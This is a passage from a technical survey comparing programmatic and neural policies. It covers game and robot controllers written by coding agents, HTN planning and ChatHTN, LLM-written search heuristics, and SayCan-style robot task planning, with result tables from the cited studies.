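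| Track | NDPS program | Network, original reward | Network, cautious reward | Share of cautious networks that finished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| G-Track-1 (training) | 1:01 | 0:54 | 1:17 | 13 of 30 |
| G-Track-2 | 1:40 | Crashed at 1,608 m | 1:48 | 0.76 |
| E-Road | 1:51 | Crashed at 1,902 m | 1:54 | 0.69 |
| Aalborg (training) | 2:38 | 1:49 | 2:24 | 4 of 15 |
| Alpine-2 | 3:16 | Crashed at 1,688 m | 3:13 | 1.00 |
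| Ruudskogen | 3:19 | Crashed at 3,232 m | 2:46 | 1.00 |

The shares for the test tracks count only the networks that had learned to complete their training track. Most of these networks transferred, and those trained on Aalborg were faster than the program on both new tracks, so the crashes were not caused simply by using a network. But few networks learned to drive. Of the 30 networks trained on G-Track-1, only about a third could also finish a lap on G-Track-2, and 4 of the 15 trained on Aalborg could finish on its test tracks. A designer can discard the failures after one lap of the training track, but has to train every network first. The program's figures come from only three runs, all of which transferred.

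Rajabpour and colleagues conjecture that if the search found programs that were faster on the training tracks, those programs would no longer generalize. They did not test this.

In Karel, the suspected cause was what each policy could see. One of the original networks saw the whole grid, while the programs saw only the squares next to the robot. The other had the same narrow view but a more complex design with memory, which was hard to train. Rajabpour and colleagues gave a simple network the narrow view plus its own last action. The last action matters because a robot going up the stairs can see exactly the same thing as one going down. The table shows average returns on the small training grids and then at 100 by 100:

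| Task | LEAPS program | Network, whole grid | Simple network, narrow view |
|---|---|---|---|
| StairClimber | 1.00, then 1.00 | 1.00, then 0.00 | 1.00, then 1.00 |
| Maze | 1.00, then 1.00 | 1.00, then 0.00 | 1.00, then 1.00 |
| TopOff | 0.81, then 0.21 | 0.32, then 0.01 | 1.00, then 1.00 |
| FourCorner | 0.45, then 0.45 | 0.29, then 0.00 | 1.00, then 1.00 |
| Harvester | 0.45, then 0.00 | 0.90, then 0.00 | 0.59, then 0.04 |

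The simple network matched or beat LEAPS on every task, although neither could harvest a large grid. The zeros in the middle column were already weak evidence about transfer. The large grid changed the size of that network's input, so Trivedi and colleagues had to retrain it from scratch, and the zeros show only that it failed to learn there. The low scores for LEAPS on TopOff and FourCorner do not show a limit of programs in general, since LEAPS had not solved those tasks on small grids either, and hill climbing is a better search method.

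The parking task gave a less clear result. Only 2 of 30 state machines could leave all 100 test spaces, which were tighter than those in training, and none of the 15 networks could. The state machines' average success rate fell from 26% in training spaces to 16% in test spaces, while the networks' fell from 86% to 18%. The state machines' drop was smaller mainly because their success rate in training was already low.

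Rajabpour and colleagues conclude that the usual benchmarks undervalue programs because they don't require anything that only programs do well. They propose tasks that need a data structure such as a stack or a queue, which networks struggle to learn. Their example is SparseMaze, a maze with corridors two squares wide, where following a wall no longer works and the agent has to remember where it has been. Over 21 rounds of revising its code, a language model wrote a breadth-first search, which keeps a queue of squares to explore. The program scored 1.00 on mazes of both 20 by 20 and 100 by 100 squares, while networks with memory averaged 0.09 and 0.11 respectively.

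This example repeats the problem that Rajabpour and colleagues found in earlier work. Their prompt gave the program the map of walls and the position of the goal, although they describe an agent that senses only the squares around it. They acknowledge that breadth-first search assumes the agent can jump between distant squares, and call the experiment a proof of concept. A fair version would make the program explore the maze with the same narrow view as the network.

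## Controllers written by coding agents

In 2024, Liu and colleagues needed a separate search to repair the Karel programs that GPT-4 wrote. By 2026, coding agents, which are language models with tools for editing files and running programs, could make many such repairs themselves. A coding agent writes a controller, runs it, studies what went wrong and edits the code, sometimes for hours. The finished controller is an ordinary program, usually in a general-purpose language such as Python, and it chooses every action without calling a language model.

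### How a program improves while the model stays the same

Weng (2026), in *Learning Beyond Gradients*, calls this method heuristic learning. Weng wanted cheap programs for testing game environments and asked OpenAI's coding agent Codex to write one for Breakout, in which a paddle bounces a ball against a wall of bricks. The agent tried out the actions and worked out which bytes of the console's memory held the positions of the ball and paddle. Its first program scored 99, and a later one scored 387. Three more rounds of changes brought the score to 864, the maximum:

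| What the agent found | What it changed | Score |
|---|---|---|
| The ball had settled into a loop that hit no new bricks | After a long time without reward, aim slightly to one side | 387 to 507 |
| The paddle ran too far ahead of fast, low balls | Aim only three steps ahead of such balls | 507 to 839 |
| Late in the game, the sideways aim pulled the paddle off target | Reduce the sideways aim as the ball comes close | 839 to 864 |

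The language model's weights stay fixed throughout. *Can AI Agents Learn Their Way to the Top?* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes the process as a loop over a program P and a development state C, which holds tools, tests, experiment records and notes. In each round the agent gathers experience, uses P and C to interpret it, and revises both. A single edit can replace the whole strategy, whereas a gradient update changes many weights slightly. An edit can also make the program much worse, so the agent needs to keep its best version.

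Besides the reward, the agent can learn from error messages, logs and replays, which often show why a program failed. When Yang and colleagues replaced detailed replays with only a report of whether the program had won, the final program was weaker in all three games they tried.

One example is Dorado, a two-player game of mining gold, upgrading heroes and attacking the opponent's base. The model GLM-5.3 started with a program that ranked 41st against human-written ones. Several heroes at one mine produce no more than the best of them alone, so the agent spread them out. It also kept track of when each mine was open, and the two changes brought the program to 14th place. Concentrating upgrades on two heroes raised it to third, and adding a cautious counterattack raised it to second. Trying a team of four heroes dropped it to 46th, and the agent went back to its best version.

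### Results in games

Weng also ran Codex on 57 Atari games without human help. After about a million game steps, the programs that read the screen had a median score of 0.32, where 1 is the human baseline, well above the score of PPO, a standard policy-gradient method, at the same point. PPO had caught up by about ten million steps, when two versions of it had medians of 0.88 and 0.92 and the programs had 0.81. The comparison leaves out the language model's computation. In Montezuma's Revenge, the best run earned 400 points, about as many as h-DQN, but it followed a fixed route of 86 multi-step actions and hardly reacted to the screen.

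*AutoHarness* (Lou, Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues, 2026) uses a small model, Gemini-2.5-Flash, to revise a game-playing program, and a tree search to pick which version to revise next. A version that makes an illegal move gets a value of 0, and any other gets 0.5 + 0.5r, where r is its reward between 0 and 1. On 16 one-player text games, the final programs earned an average reward of 0.870, compared with 0.844 for GPT-5.2 with high thinking, which chose every move itself. But the programs scored higher on only three games, while GPT-5.2 scored higher on five and the other eight were ties, so the programs' higher average came from larger margins. GPT-5.2 also played each game only five times.

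Lou and colleagues left two-player games out of this test because such games require reasoning about the opponent's strategy, often by searching through possible moves during play. To support that search, the agent would also have to write an accurate simulation of the game.

Stronger agents have since written controllers for games with opponents. In Huang and Xiao (2026), *Compiled Agency*, an agent receives a description of a game, its raw interface and an empty file, with no example program and no stated time limit. The researchers freeze every version of the program and later test it on games the agent never saw. The table shows the average share of games won against the built-in opponents:

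| Model that wrote the controller | StarCraft II, "Elite" | StarCraft II, "Cheater: Insane" | Civilization, normal one-on-one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0% | – | – |
| Claude Fable 5 | 59% | 0% | 5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 92% | 69% | 100% |

Astra's three controllers for "Cheater: Insane", the hardest built-in opponent, won 16, 5 and 12 of 16 games, so results still varied a lot between sessions. Built-in opponents are also an easier test than the human players AlphaStar faced.

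The agents needed practice to reach these results. On an unpublished dungeon game, programs written in one attempt cleared at most 27% of test games on average with any model. Access to the game raised the average clear rate by 10 to 78 percentage points, depending on the model.

The agents were less careful about checking their final programs. In 65 of 91 sessions on the dungeon game, the last round of tests used only starting positions that the agent had already tried. Huang and Xiao split some sessions in two and gave one half fresh test cases. With Fable 5, the half with fresh cases produced the better program in all nine completed pairs, by 12.4 points on average. Fresh cases had no clear effect with Opus 5, whose programs were mostly near the maximum already, or with Sonnet 5, which made little use of the tests. More work did not guarantee a good program. One agent spent about 190 hours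 on Civilization, played about 300 versions, and produced a controller that lost all 16 test games.

Yang and colleagues used harder opponents, 1,920 programs that people had written for 12 games in a university competition. Claude Opus 5.5 ranked first in six games, and none of the seven models tested ranked first in the other six. Tripling the number of practice matches in four of the games improved GLM-5.3's rank in two, but it did not reach first in any. The agents did worse in games with longer rules, but those games also had the most human programs to beat, so the length of the rules may not be the cause.

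### Cooperation with unfamiliar partners

In *zero-shot coordination*, agents developed separately have to work together the first time they meet. Agents that practice only with copies of themselves tend to invent private conventions. On one layout of the cooking game Overcooked V2, networks trained this way averaged 145 points with their own copies and −81 with networks from other training runs.

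In *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators*, Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents two hours to write a program that would cooperate well with unfamiliar partners. These agents, too, could test their program only with copies of itself. On the same layout, programs by Claude Fable 5.1 averaged 174 points with their own copies and 172 with programs from other sessions. Coding agents had the best scores with unfamiliar partners on all six layouts.

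They did less well in Hanabi, a card game in which players give one another hints. Their programs scored at most 22 points with copies of themselves, compared with more than 24 for trained networks. Chirra and colleagues suspect that it is hard to write code that draws the right conclusions from a long history of hints. They therefore trained a network by ordinary self-play and added a penalty for departing from the program's choices:

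loss = self-play loss − 0.2 × log π(action the program would choose)

The program serves here as advice that the network can overrule. When advised by a program that GPT-6 Astra wrote, the network scored 24.3 when paired with copies of itself and 22.0 when paired with a bot that follows human conventions. Astra's programs alone scored 20.0 with that bot.

### Comparisons with search and deep reinforcement learning

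In Gumin, Liu and colleagues (2026), *Synthesizing Reactive Character Behaviors for Continuous Games via Programmatic Policy Search*, a coding agent and an exhaustive search worked in the same small language on 14 games. Each had 20 minutes per game. The search tried every short program, apart from those that matched a list of redundant or unhelpful patterns. Scores are relative to the search:

| Method | Average score | Programs tested per game |
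|---|---|---|
| Coding agent | 0.76 | 539 |
| Exhaustive search | 1.00 | 1,990,000 |
| Both together | 1.23 | 171,000 |

In one game, a mouse can press a button to make cheese appear. The search found a program in which the mouse presses it many times before collecting anything. The agent missed this strategy, and when Gumin and colleagues showed it the better program, it usually attributed the miss to too narrow a view of the task and too little exploration. When the two methods worked together, the agent wrote a partial program with one gap, and the search tried every short expression that fitted. Search thus filled the gap instead of reinforcement learning. The time limit probably held the agent back, since the StarCraft sessions lasted hours.

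The combined method did better than PPO in 10 of the 14 games, but PPO had a higher average because of very high scores in two games. The scores come from each policy's worst run, which penalizes a network that is good on average but unreliable.

*Heuristic Learning for Active Flow Control Using Coding Agents* (Garnier, Viquerat and Hachem, 2026) compares controllers written by coding agents with networks trained by deep reinforcement learning. The comparison covers 13 fluid-control tasks, such as using small jets to reduce drag, and both methods had the same number of simulation steps. The agents' best controller beat the best network on eight tasks, matched it on two and lost on three.

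### What the designer still provides

In most of these experiments, the designer supplies a description, an interface and a way to score attempts, but doesn't tell the agent how the task breaks into parts. The agent works out the stages and conditions itself. A language model writes the finished controller, which has as much explicit structure as one of Parr and Russell's machines.

Some of the designer's knowledge remains in the interface. In *Game2Player* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), programs for web games read named fields, such as the positions of visible objects, instead of pixels. If a field is missing, the coding agent asks the agent that builds the environment to add it. When the researchers rebuilt 20 games using such requests and fault reports, the number of tasks that programs could solve rose from 34 to 46. The programs depend on these fields as heavily as a reward machine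 depends on its labelling function, which does much the same job.

A designer can also give advice in English. When Chirra and colleagues added a written description of human Hanabi conventions, Fable's programs scored 20.3 with the convention-following bot, up from 14.9.

The model also has knowledge from pretraining, so the number of practice games understates the experience behind a program. Memorized solutions are an unlikely explanation for the programs' success. GPT-6 Astra could not name any of the six Overcooked V2 layouts, but its programs still beat every earlier method with unfamiliar partners. Coding agents also did well on two layouts that Chirra and colleagues designed themselves. General knowledge of games and cooperation probably helped, and shared training data may also lead separate sessions to choose the same conventions.

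### How long the programs become

Some of the programs are short enough to check by hand. One of Garnier and colleagues' tasks is to keep a film of liquid smooth as it flows past five jets. Apart from limits on the size of the command, the controller for jet j is:

shape = mean − 0.58 × slope + 0.92 × curvature − 0.23 × last value

command = 0.03 − 0.35 × 0.95ʲ × (shape 11 steps ago)

action = 0.16 × command + 0.84 × previous action

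The first line summarizes the wave upstream of the jet. The delay gives the wave time to reach the jet, and the last line prevents sudden changes. To adapt the controller to ten jets, the agent kept this form and changed a few constants. For example, it shortened the delay from 11 steps to 8.

Such programs stay short because people ask for short code. Garnier and colleagues' procedure includes a step that removes unnecessary parts, and Weng told the agent to simplify its code after every new best score. Without such steps, an agent tends to keep adding special cases. The Dorado program ran to more than 470 lines of C++, with hand-tuned penalties for sending heroes to the wrong mine. A person can read any one of those lines, but predicting how they will work together is much harder. Weng argues that length is a poor measure, because 500 well-organized lines can be easier to maintain than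 80 lines that all affect one another.

### Perception and motor control

Weng doubts that an agent could write plain Python code that recognizes everyday objects in photographs without a neural network. The Atari programs avoid this problem because the games draw objects in a few fixed colors.

Fine motor control also needed outside help. For a simulated four-legged robot called Ant, Codex wrote a rhythmic walk that scored 3,162. The score passed 6,000 only after Codex added planning with a copy of the simulator's physics, and a physical robot has no such exact copy of its world. In one version, the program simulated 48 possible corrections, each eight steps long, before every real step. The count of practice steps appears to leave out these 384 simulated steps.

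In *PyRUA-Dex* (Ruan, Lv and colleagues, 2026), coding agents wrote programs for robot hands with up to 22 driven joints. On a set of simulated tasks, the programs succeeded 81.0% of the time, compared with 40.3% for the best trained network. The agents had a library of arm and hand movements and a neural network that locates objects, so they did not start from raw images and joint commands. *CaP-X* (Fu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) points out that such ready-made parts make it hard to tell how much of the success is due to the agent.

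Long tasks also need every stage to be reliable. If each of five stages works 80% of the time, the whole task succeeds about 33% of the time (0.8⁵). Ruan and colleagues therefore had the agent measure each stage's success rate over many layouts and repair the weakest stage first.

In *Pixel Code Policy*, Jiang, Hong and colleagues (2026) gave the agent 50 demonstrations of each task instead of the library and the object-finding network. The agent wrote programs that find objects with older techniques, such as color matching, and fit their movements to the demonstrations. On average, these programs succeeded more often than the neural policies they were compared with, both on 15 physical tasks and on 50 simulated ones. The researchers gave the agent another demonstration to adapt the code to a dark room with a moving light, or to a towel of a new color. Neither robot project shows that an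 agent can write such controllers from camera images and a reward alone.

Contact is hard to judge from images, so better sensors can also help. In *FORCA*, Tan, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave a coding agent force readings from a robot's wrist. The agent's programs grasped objects more accurately and lost contact less often while wiping and peeling than the programs it wrote with only a camera.

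## Hierarchical task networks and their use with language models

A planner uses a model of what each action does to work out a sequence of actions before the agent moves, whereas a coding agent tests a controller by running it. In hierarchical task network (HTN) planning, the designer also writes methods that break large tasks into smaller ones, and the planner applies them until only executable actions remain. This process involves no learning from reward, so the designer has to write far more than a policy sketch or a reward machine requires.

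### Tasks, methods and operators

An HTN planner starts with a state, which is a set of facts, and a list of tasks. A primitive task is a single action. The designer writes an operator for it, with preconditions, a list of facts the action deletes and a list of facts it adds:

new state = (old state − deleted facts) ∪ added facts

To break down a compound task, the designer writes one or more methods, each with preconditions and a list of subtasks. A MAXQ task graph also lists the subtasks a task may call, but the agent learns their order.

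Suppose a parcel at a depot has to go to a shop. Two vans stand in a garage. Van 1 has fuel for one trip and van 2 has fuel for two. The designer could write:

| Task | Preconditions | Subtasks or effects |
|---|---|---|
| deliver(p), compound | p is at x and should go to y; v is a van | send(v, x), load(v, p), send(v, y), unload(v, p) |
| send(v, x), compound, first method | v is at x | None |
| send(v, x), compound, second method | v is at another place w | drive(v, w, x) |
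| drive(v, w, x), primitive | v is at w with fuel for a trip | v is at x and has fuel for one trip fewer |
| load(v, p), primitive | v and p are in the same place | p is in v |
| unload(v, p), primitive | p is in v | p is where v is |

The planner always works on the task at the front of its list:

| Step | Task | What the planner does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | deliver(parcel) | Chooses van 1 and replaces the task with its four subtasks |
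| 2 | send(van 1, depot) | Applies the second method, which gives drive(van 1, garage, depot) |
| 3 | drive(van 1, garage, depot) | Adds the action to the plan; van 1 is now at the depot without fuel |
| 4 | load(van 1, parcel) | Adds the action to the plan |
| 5 | send(van 1, shop) | Applies the second method, which gives drive(van 1, depot, shop) |
| 6 | drive(van 1, depot, shop) | Finds that the operator does not apply, because van 1 has no fuel |
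| 7 | deliver(parcel) | Goes back to step 1, the last choice with an untried option, restores the state and chooses van 2 |

With van 2 every step succeeds, and the plan has four actions: drive to the depot, load, drive to the shop, and unload. The designer could have avoided the backtrack by adding a precondition that the van has enough fuel for both trips.

SHOP (Simple Hierarchical Ordered Planner), which Nau, Cao and colleagues introduced in 1999, plans tasks in the order the agent will carry them out, so it has the complete state available whenever it checks a precondition. Preconditions can therefore include arithmetic on quantities such as fuel.

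### From NOAH to SHOP2

The first HTN planners were built long before HTN planning had a formal theory. *Complexity Results for HTN Planning* (Erol, Hendler and Nau, 1994) lists Sacerdoti's NOAH (1975) and Tate's NONLIN (1977), followed by DEVISER and SIPE in the 1980s. Most practical planning systems of that period used HTNs, but some researchers dismissed them as a trick for speeding up search. *Semantics for Hierarchical Task-Network Planning* (1994), by the same researchers as *Complexity Results*, defines HTN planning formally and presents an algorithm, with proofs that it is sound (it returns only correct plans) and complete (it finds a plan whenever one exists).

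SHOP grew out of planners for single applications, such as the card-playing code that helped Bridge Baron win the 1997 world championship of computer bridge. SHOP had to finish one task before starting the next. If two parcels had to go from the depot to the shop, it would deliver the first, and van 2 would then have no fuel to return for the second. Its successor, SHOP2, can interleave the subtasks of different tasks, so van 2 can load both parcels before it leaves. In SHOP, the designer would have had to write a special method for pairs of parcels. *Total-Order Planning with Partially Ordered Subtasks* (Nau, Muñoz-Avila and colleagues, 2001) reports a case in which interleaving made it possible to write much simpler methods for SHOP2 and still get plans of similar quality.

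### Plans that the methods exclude

A classical planner may use any sequence of actions that reaches its goal, whereas an HTN planner may use only sequences that its methods can produce. Erol and colleagues give the example of someone who needs to be in New York but has no driver's licence. A classical planner could propose learning to drive and getting a licence first. A designer who finds this unacceptable can write a driving method that applies only if the traveller already has a licence. Similarly, if the operators in the delivery problem included siphoning fuel from one van to another, a classical planner might do that to rescue van 1, but an HTN planner could do so only if a method listed it.

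Methods can also describe tasks that cannot be expressed as goals. Buying a house achieves the goal of having one but does not accomplish the task of building one. A round trip to New York ends in the state where it began, so a planner that checks only the final state would return an empty plan.

Erol and colleagues proved that HTN planning is strictly more expressive than classical planning, so much so that no algorithm can decide for every HTN problem whether a plan exists. Their proof turns the rules of two grammars into methods and lets the planner interleave one task for each grammar. The preconditions force every symbol from the first grammar to match the next symbol from the second. A plan then exists only if the two grammars can produce the same string, and whether they can is known to be undecidable. A systematic search will eventually find a plan if there is one, but may run forever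 if there is none.

Some restrictions make the question decidable:

| Restriction on the tasks | Can an algorithm decide whether a plan exists? |
|---|---|
| None | No |
| No task can lead back to itself through its subtasks | Yes |
| All tasks and subtasks have a fixed order | Yes, in at most doubly exponential time |
| Each list has at most one compound task, in a fixed position relative to the others | Yes, though it can take exponential memory |
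| Only primitive tasks | Yes (NP-complete) |

The fourth case is about as hard as classical planning. SHOP belongs to the third, but its depth-first search can still run forever if it follows a method that keeps calling itself. These results describe the worst case, and designers write methods to steer the planner away from it.

### The value and labour of hand-written knowledge

The best evidence on what such knowledge is worth comes from a 2002 competition that Long and Fox (2003) describe in *The 3rd International Planning Competition*. Fourteen planners took part, three of them with knowledge that their teams wrote for each type of problem. The table compares these three with the three automatic planners that solved the most:

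| Planner | Hand-written knowledge | Solved | Attempted |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHOP2 | HTN methods | 899 | 904 |
| TLPlan | Rules in temporal logic | 894 | 894 |
| TALPlanner | Rules in temporal logic | 610 | 610 |
| LPG | None | 372 | 428 |
| MIPS | None | 331 | 508 |
| FF | None | 237 | 284 |

The planners with hand-written knowledge were given larger problems than the automatic planners. FF, an automatic planner, also tried 76 of those and solved 70, so size alone did not prevent automatic planning. Hand-written knowledge made a clearer difference in a satellite task where the formal goals were trivial and the score was the amount of data collected. FF met the goals with short plans that collected no data, while SHOP2 and TLPlan collected far more than either automatic planner that tried the task.

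These results support hand-written knowledge in general more than HTN methods in particular. Both HTN methods and TLPlan's rules worked, although methods describe what to do and TLPlan's rules describe which states to avoid. Long and Fox could not separate a planner's contribution from that of its rules. They also hoped to measure the effort of writing the rules but found no useful way to do it. One team told them that its results would have been significantly worse with less preparation time.

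Hand-written knowledge can also contain mistakes. In the 2000 competition, the SHOP team described two types of problem incorrectly, so SHOP produced wrong solutions and the judges disqualified it from both types. The team then wrote a program to translate operators from PDDL, the competition's standard language, but still had to add the methods by hand. However, a problem is sometimes easier to write as an HTN than in PDDL. *SHOP2* (Nau, Au and colleagues, 2003) reports that one complex transport problem was fairly easy to write as an HTN, while putting it into PDDL for the other teams took several months.

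Nau and colleagues list production scheduling, spacecraft operations and evacuation planning as practical uses of HTN planners, and *Provenance-Based Assessment of Plans in Context* (2020) adds air operations and drones. Neither source gives figures for what the methods saved in these applications or how much work they took to write.

### ChatHTN and what its planner checks

An ordinary HTN planner stops when it lacks a method it needs. Before language models, researchers tried to fill such gaps by having systems learn the missing methods. A 2005 system by Choi and Langley called a classical planner when it reached a gap and learned from the resulting plan. HTN-Maker (2008) learned methods from recorded plans, and a 2014 system by Zhuo, Muñoz-Avila and Yang learned methods and operators together from partly observed plans. These systems needed working plans to learn from, or a planner that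 could produce them.

The planner in *ChatHTN* (Muñoz-Avila, Aha and Rizzo, 2025) works like SHOP until no method leads to a plan for a task, and then it queries ChatGPT. In the paper's example, a package has to travel to another city by truck, plane and truck, but the planner has no method for the plane stage.

The planner prompts ChatGPT to break the task down using only the operators provided. The prompt includes the task, its preconditions and effects, the current state and the operators. The planner then prompts ChatGPT to rewrite its answer as a plain list of operator names and arguments. A correct answer lists the steps for loading the package onto a plane, flying to the second airport and unloading the package.

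The planner puts these actions at the front of its task list, followed by a verifier task. The verifier changes nothing, but its precondition is that the package is at the second airport, which is the declared effect of the plane stage. If the answer loads a plane that is somewhere else, the loading operator does not apply and the attempt fails. If the answer omits the unloading step, every action works but the verifier fails. Otherwise the planner continues with the second truck.

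ChatHTN is sound in the sense that every action in a plan it returns is executable according to the operators, and each compound task's declared effects are true when that task's actions end. This does not guarantee that the operators describe the world correctly. ChatHTN is not complete, so it can fail on a problem that has a solution.

The guarantee also doesn't cover how a plan achieves the effects. Suppose the method for driving to New York is missing and ChatGPT proposes getting a licence first. If the operators allow it, the verifier accepts the plan because the traveller ends up in New York. The model can therefore reintroduce a plan that the designer wrote the methods to exclude. For a round trip, a verifier that only checks whether the traveller is home would accept an empty plan. To rule this out, the designer would have to add a fact such as "has visited New York" to the state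 and the declared effects.

Muñoz-Avila and colleagues tested ChatHTN with GPT-4 Turbo on one problem in each of three domains: package transport, a household robot, and search and rescue. They removed methods one at a time or removed all the methods for one task, and allowed up to five attempts. ChatHTN found a plan every time, usually on the first attempt, but it needed four or five attempts when the main methods for transporting packages were missing. When they made a problem unsolvable, ChatGPT still proposed actions, and the planner rejected them.

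They also put verifiers after their own hand-written methods. Those methods were reliable by themselves, but when combined with ChatGPT's answers, they sometimes produced plans that failed to accomplish the task.

### Turning answers into reusable methods

ChatHTN forgets each answer, so it may pay for the same query many times. Xu and Muñoz-Avila (2025), in *Online Learning of HTN Methods for integrated LLM-HTN Planning*, turn every answer that passes the verifier into a method. The learner works backward from the task's effects to find out which facts the actions need:

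needed before an action = (needed after it − facts it adds) ∪ its preconditions

In the delivery problem, suppose the answer is to load the parcel into van 2, drive from the depot to the shop and unload, and the required effect is that the parcel is at the shop:

| Just before | Facts needed |
|---|---|
| Unload | The parcel is in van 2; van 2 is at the shop |
| Drive | The parcel is in van 2; van 2 is at the depot with fuel for a trip |
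| Load | The parcel is at the depot; van 2 is at the depot with fuel for a trip |

The learner then replaces the specific names with variables, so the new method applies to any destination and to any parcel and van that are in the same place, if the van has fuel.

Xu and Muñoz-Avila tested this on ten random problems in each of two domains, removing one method at a time. Learning consistently reduced the number of queries, and the planner solved at least as many problems as without learning, partly because fewer queries meant fewer chances of a wrong answer. They deleted the learned methods after every problem, so all the savings came from tasks that recurred within a single problem.

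Both versions often failed when a top-level method was missing, because the language model then had to write the whole plan, which could exceed 40 actions. The learner also cannot produce methods that call themselves. It learns a method for rescuing exactly two survivors from a location with two, and has to query the model again when it finds three. A hand-written method that rescues one survivor and then calls itself works for any number.

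### Language models without a written hierarchy

Two studies by another group tested a language model without hand-written methods. In *A Roadmap to Guide the Integration of LLMs in Hierarchical Planning*, Puerta-Merino, Núñez-Molina and colleagues (2025) classify the places where a model could help: defining the problem, finding the plan, and translating or explaining the result. As a baseline, they gave Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B problems from a 2023 HTN competition and asked it for a plan and its decomposition, without a planner.

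The model produced 25 correct plans, 18 of them for the card game FreeCell, and no correct decomposition. The paper gives the success rate as 3% in one place and 4% in another. It reports a total of 614 problems, but the 15 domains in its table add up to 534, which makes the rate about 5%. On about two thirds of the problems, the model's plan did not have the required format.

In *Towards a General Framework for HTN Modeling with LLMs* (2025), the same four researchers gave the language model a different job. It wrote the problem description, and an ordinary planner then looked for a plan. Gemini 2.0 Flash did this for 2,270 tasks described in English, once as a classical planning problem and once as an HTN:

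| Result | Classical | HTN |
|---|---|---|
| Output in the requested format | 33.4% | 39.8% |
| Description that the planner could load | 20.3% | 1.3% |
| Planner found a plan | 17.7% | 0.75% |

The last row, only 17 tasks for HTNs, is an upper limit on success because the planner may have solved the wrong problem. In one example, the planner found a plan even though the model's method for moving a block to the table left out the step of unstacking it first.

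The comparison put HTNs at a disadvantage. The English descriptions listed actions and goals but no decompositions, so the model had to invent the hierarchy, and it had only one attempt and no error messages. The model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, is also several generations old. More recent models write reward machines almost without error when the task description is clear, so they would probably do much better at writing HTNs too, but the comparison did not test this.

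### Search heuristics written by language models

Another option is to keep the designer's methods and use the language model only to guide the search, by having it write a heuristic. A heuristic estimates how many actions remain from a given point, so that the planner can try the most promising options first. In *Hierarchical Task Network Planning with LLM-Generated Heuristics*, Meneguzzi, Buchweitz and colleagues (2026) had nine language models write heuristics as Python functions for seven domains. Each function takes the current state and the list of remaining tasks as input.

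One of the domains involves moving stacked crates between depots. A standard heuristic, TDG, estimates each remaining task using the method that needs the fewest actions. For placing a crate, that is the method that applies when the crate is already in place. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a function that uses the state instead. It counts four actions for every crate in the way and five for moving the crate itself. For a crate with two others on top that must move to a clear spot elsewhere, the estimate is therefore 13 actions.

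Meneguzzi and colleagues ran these heuristics in a planner called PyTrich and compared them with PANDA, whose heuristics powered the winners of every fixed-order category in the 2023 competition. The table shows how many of 180 problems each solved within 30 minutes:

| Heuristic | All 180 problems | Without the Robot domain |
|---|---|---|
| PyTrich, landmark counting | 130 | 119 |
| PyTrich, TDG | 132 | 121 |
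| PyTrich, language models, fixed in advance | 143 | 132 |
| PyTrich, language models, best in hindsight | 155 | 144 |
| PANDA, best single heuristic | 153 | 133 |

The third row uses one language model and one search algorithm for each domain, chosen after a test on the smallest problem. This still involves some hindsight, because a problem counts as solved if any of that model's candidate functions solved it. The fourth row uses the best model for each problem, chosen after seeing the results, which no real user could do. In the Robot domain, PANDA solved all 20 problems and every PyTrich heuristic solved only the same 11, which suggests that PyTrich's planner was the limit. Without that domain, the heuristics fixed in advance did about as well as PANDA.

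Of 928 candidate functions, only 563 passed a basic check of the code and 482 solved at least one problem. PyTrich uses a heuristic only to order the search, so a bad one can make the planner run out of time but cannot lead to an incorrect plan or to one the methods exclude. ChatHTN gives the language model more influence through its queries and guarantees only the declared effects.

### The knowledge a designer still has to write

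Language models now do some of the work of filling gaps in a set of methods and most of the work of writing search heuristics for a new domain. Researchers tested gap filling by removing a method or two from complete domain descriptions, so the results show that a model can repair a nearly finished hierarchy, which is easier than writing a whole one.

In every successful system described here, people still supplied the operators, the declared effects and the main methods. The planner cannot check any of these. If the designer forgets that driving uses fuel, the planner can produce a plan that is sound according to the declared effects, but van 1 will run out of fuel on the way to the shop.

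A language model that writes the operators can make the same mistake. Puerta-Merino and colleagues note that comparing the resulting plan with a known solution does not show whether the model's description is correct, because a correct description can lead to a different plan and a wrong one can produce the expected plan by coincidence. Someone who understands the task still has to check the description, and a hierarchy of named tasks with stated conditions is at least readable.

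## Task plans written by language models and carried out directly

ChatHTN tests every step that ChatGPT proposes against hand-written operators before it accepts a plan. Most language-model agents skip this test. The model writes a step, and a trained robot skill, a program, a web tool or the model itself carries it out. This approach doesn't require a formal description of the task, but the plan may contain steps the agent cannot perform.

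### Choosing a skill the robot can perform

Ahn, Brohan and colleagues (2022), in *Do As I Can, Not As I Say*, connected a language model to a one-armed mobile robot in an office kitchen. The robot had a set of trained skills, each with a short name such as "find a sponge". At each step their system, SayCan, picks the skill with the highest score:

score = p(name | instruction, steps so far) × p(success | state, skill)

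The first factor is the probability that the language model gives the skill's name as the next line of the plan. The second comes from a value function, which Ahn and colleagues trained by reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure. Without discounting, a skill's value is its probability of success.

Suppose someone says "I spilled my drink, can you help?" while the robot faces an empty counter. With numbers invented for illustration, the choice looks like this:

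| Skill | Language model | Chance of success | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up the sponge | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Find a sponge | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.27 |
| Find an apple | 0.02 | 0.90 | 0.018 |

The language model alone would select "pick up the sponge" even with no sponge there, while SayCan looks for one first. It then adds "find a sponge" to the plan and scores all the skills again. With a sponge in view, the chance of picking it up successfully might be 0.85, and that skill would probably score highest. The process ends when "done" has the highest score.

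Ahn and colleagues tested SayCan on 101 instructions. In a copy of the kitchen where the robot had trained, SayCan chose a correct plan for 84% of them and completed 74%. In the real kitchen, the figures were 81% and 60%. Without the value functions, 67% of plans were correct. The value functions helped most with instructions that depended on the robot's current situation, raising the share of correct plans from 18% to 64%.

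The language model caused 65% of the errors, often by ending the plan too early, for example after the robot had brought only one of two objects. PaLM planned 84% of the instructions correctly, compared with 70% for FLAN, an older model. Weak skills also caused failures. On 21 requests involving a drawer, every plan was correct, but the robot completed only 33% of the requests.

### Plans as programs and libraries of skills

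A SayCan plan is a list of skill names. In *Code as Policies* (2022), also from Google's robotics group, the language model writes a Python program that calls functions for detecting objects and moving the robot. A program can include loops, conditions and calculated positions, so it can express "move each block to the left of the nearest bowl". If the program calls a function that does not exist, the model writes that function too. Using this technique, the model also solved 39.8% of the programming problems in HumanEval, the best result at the time.

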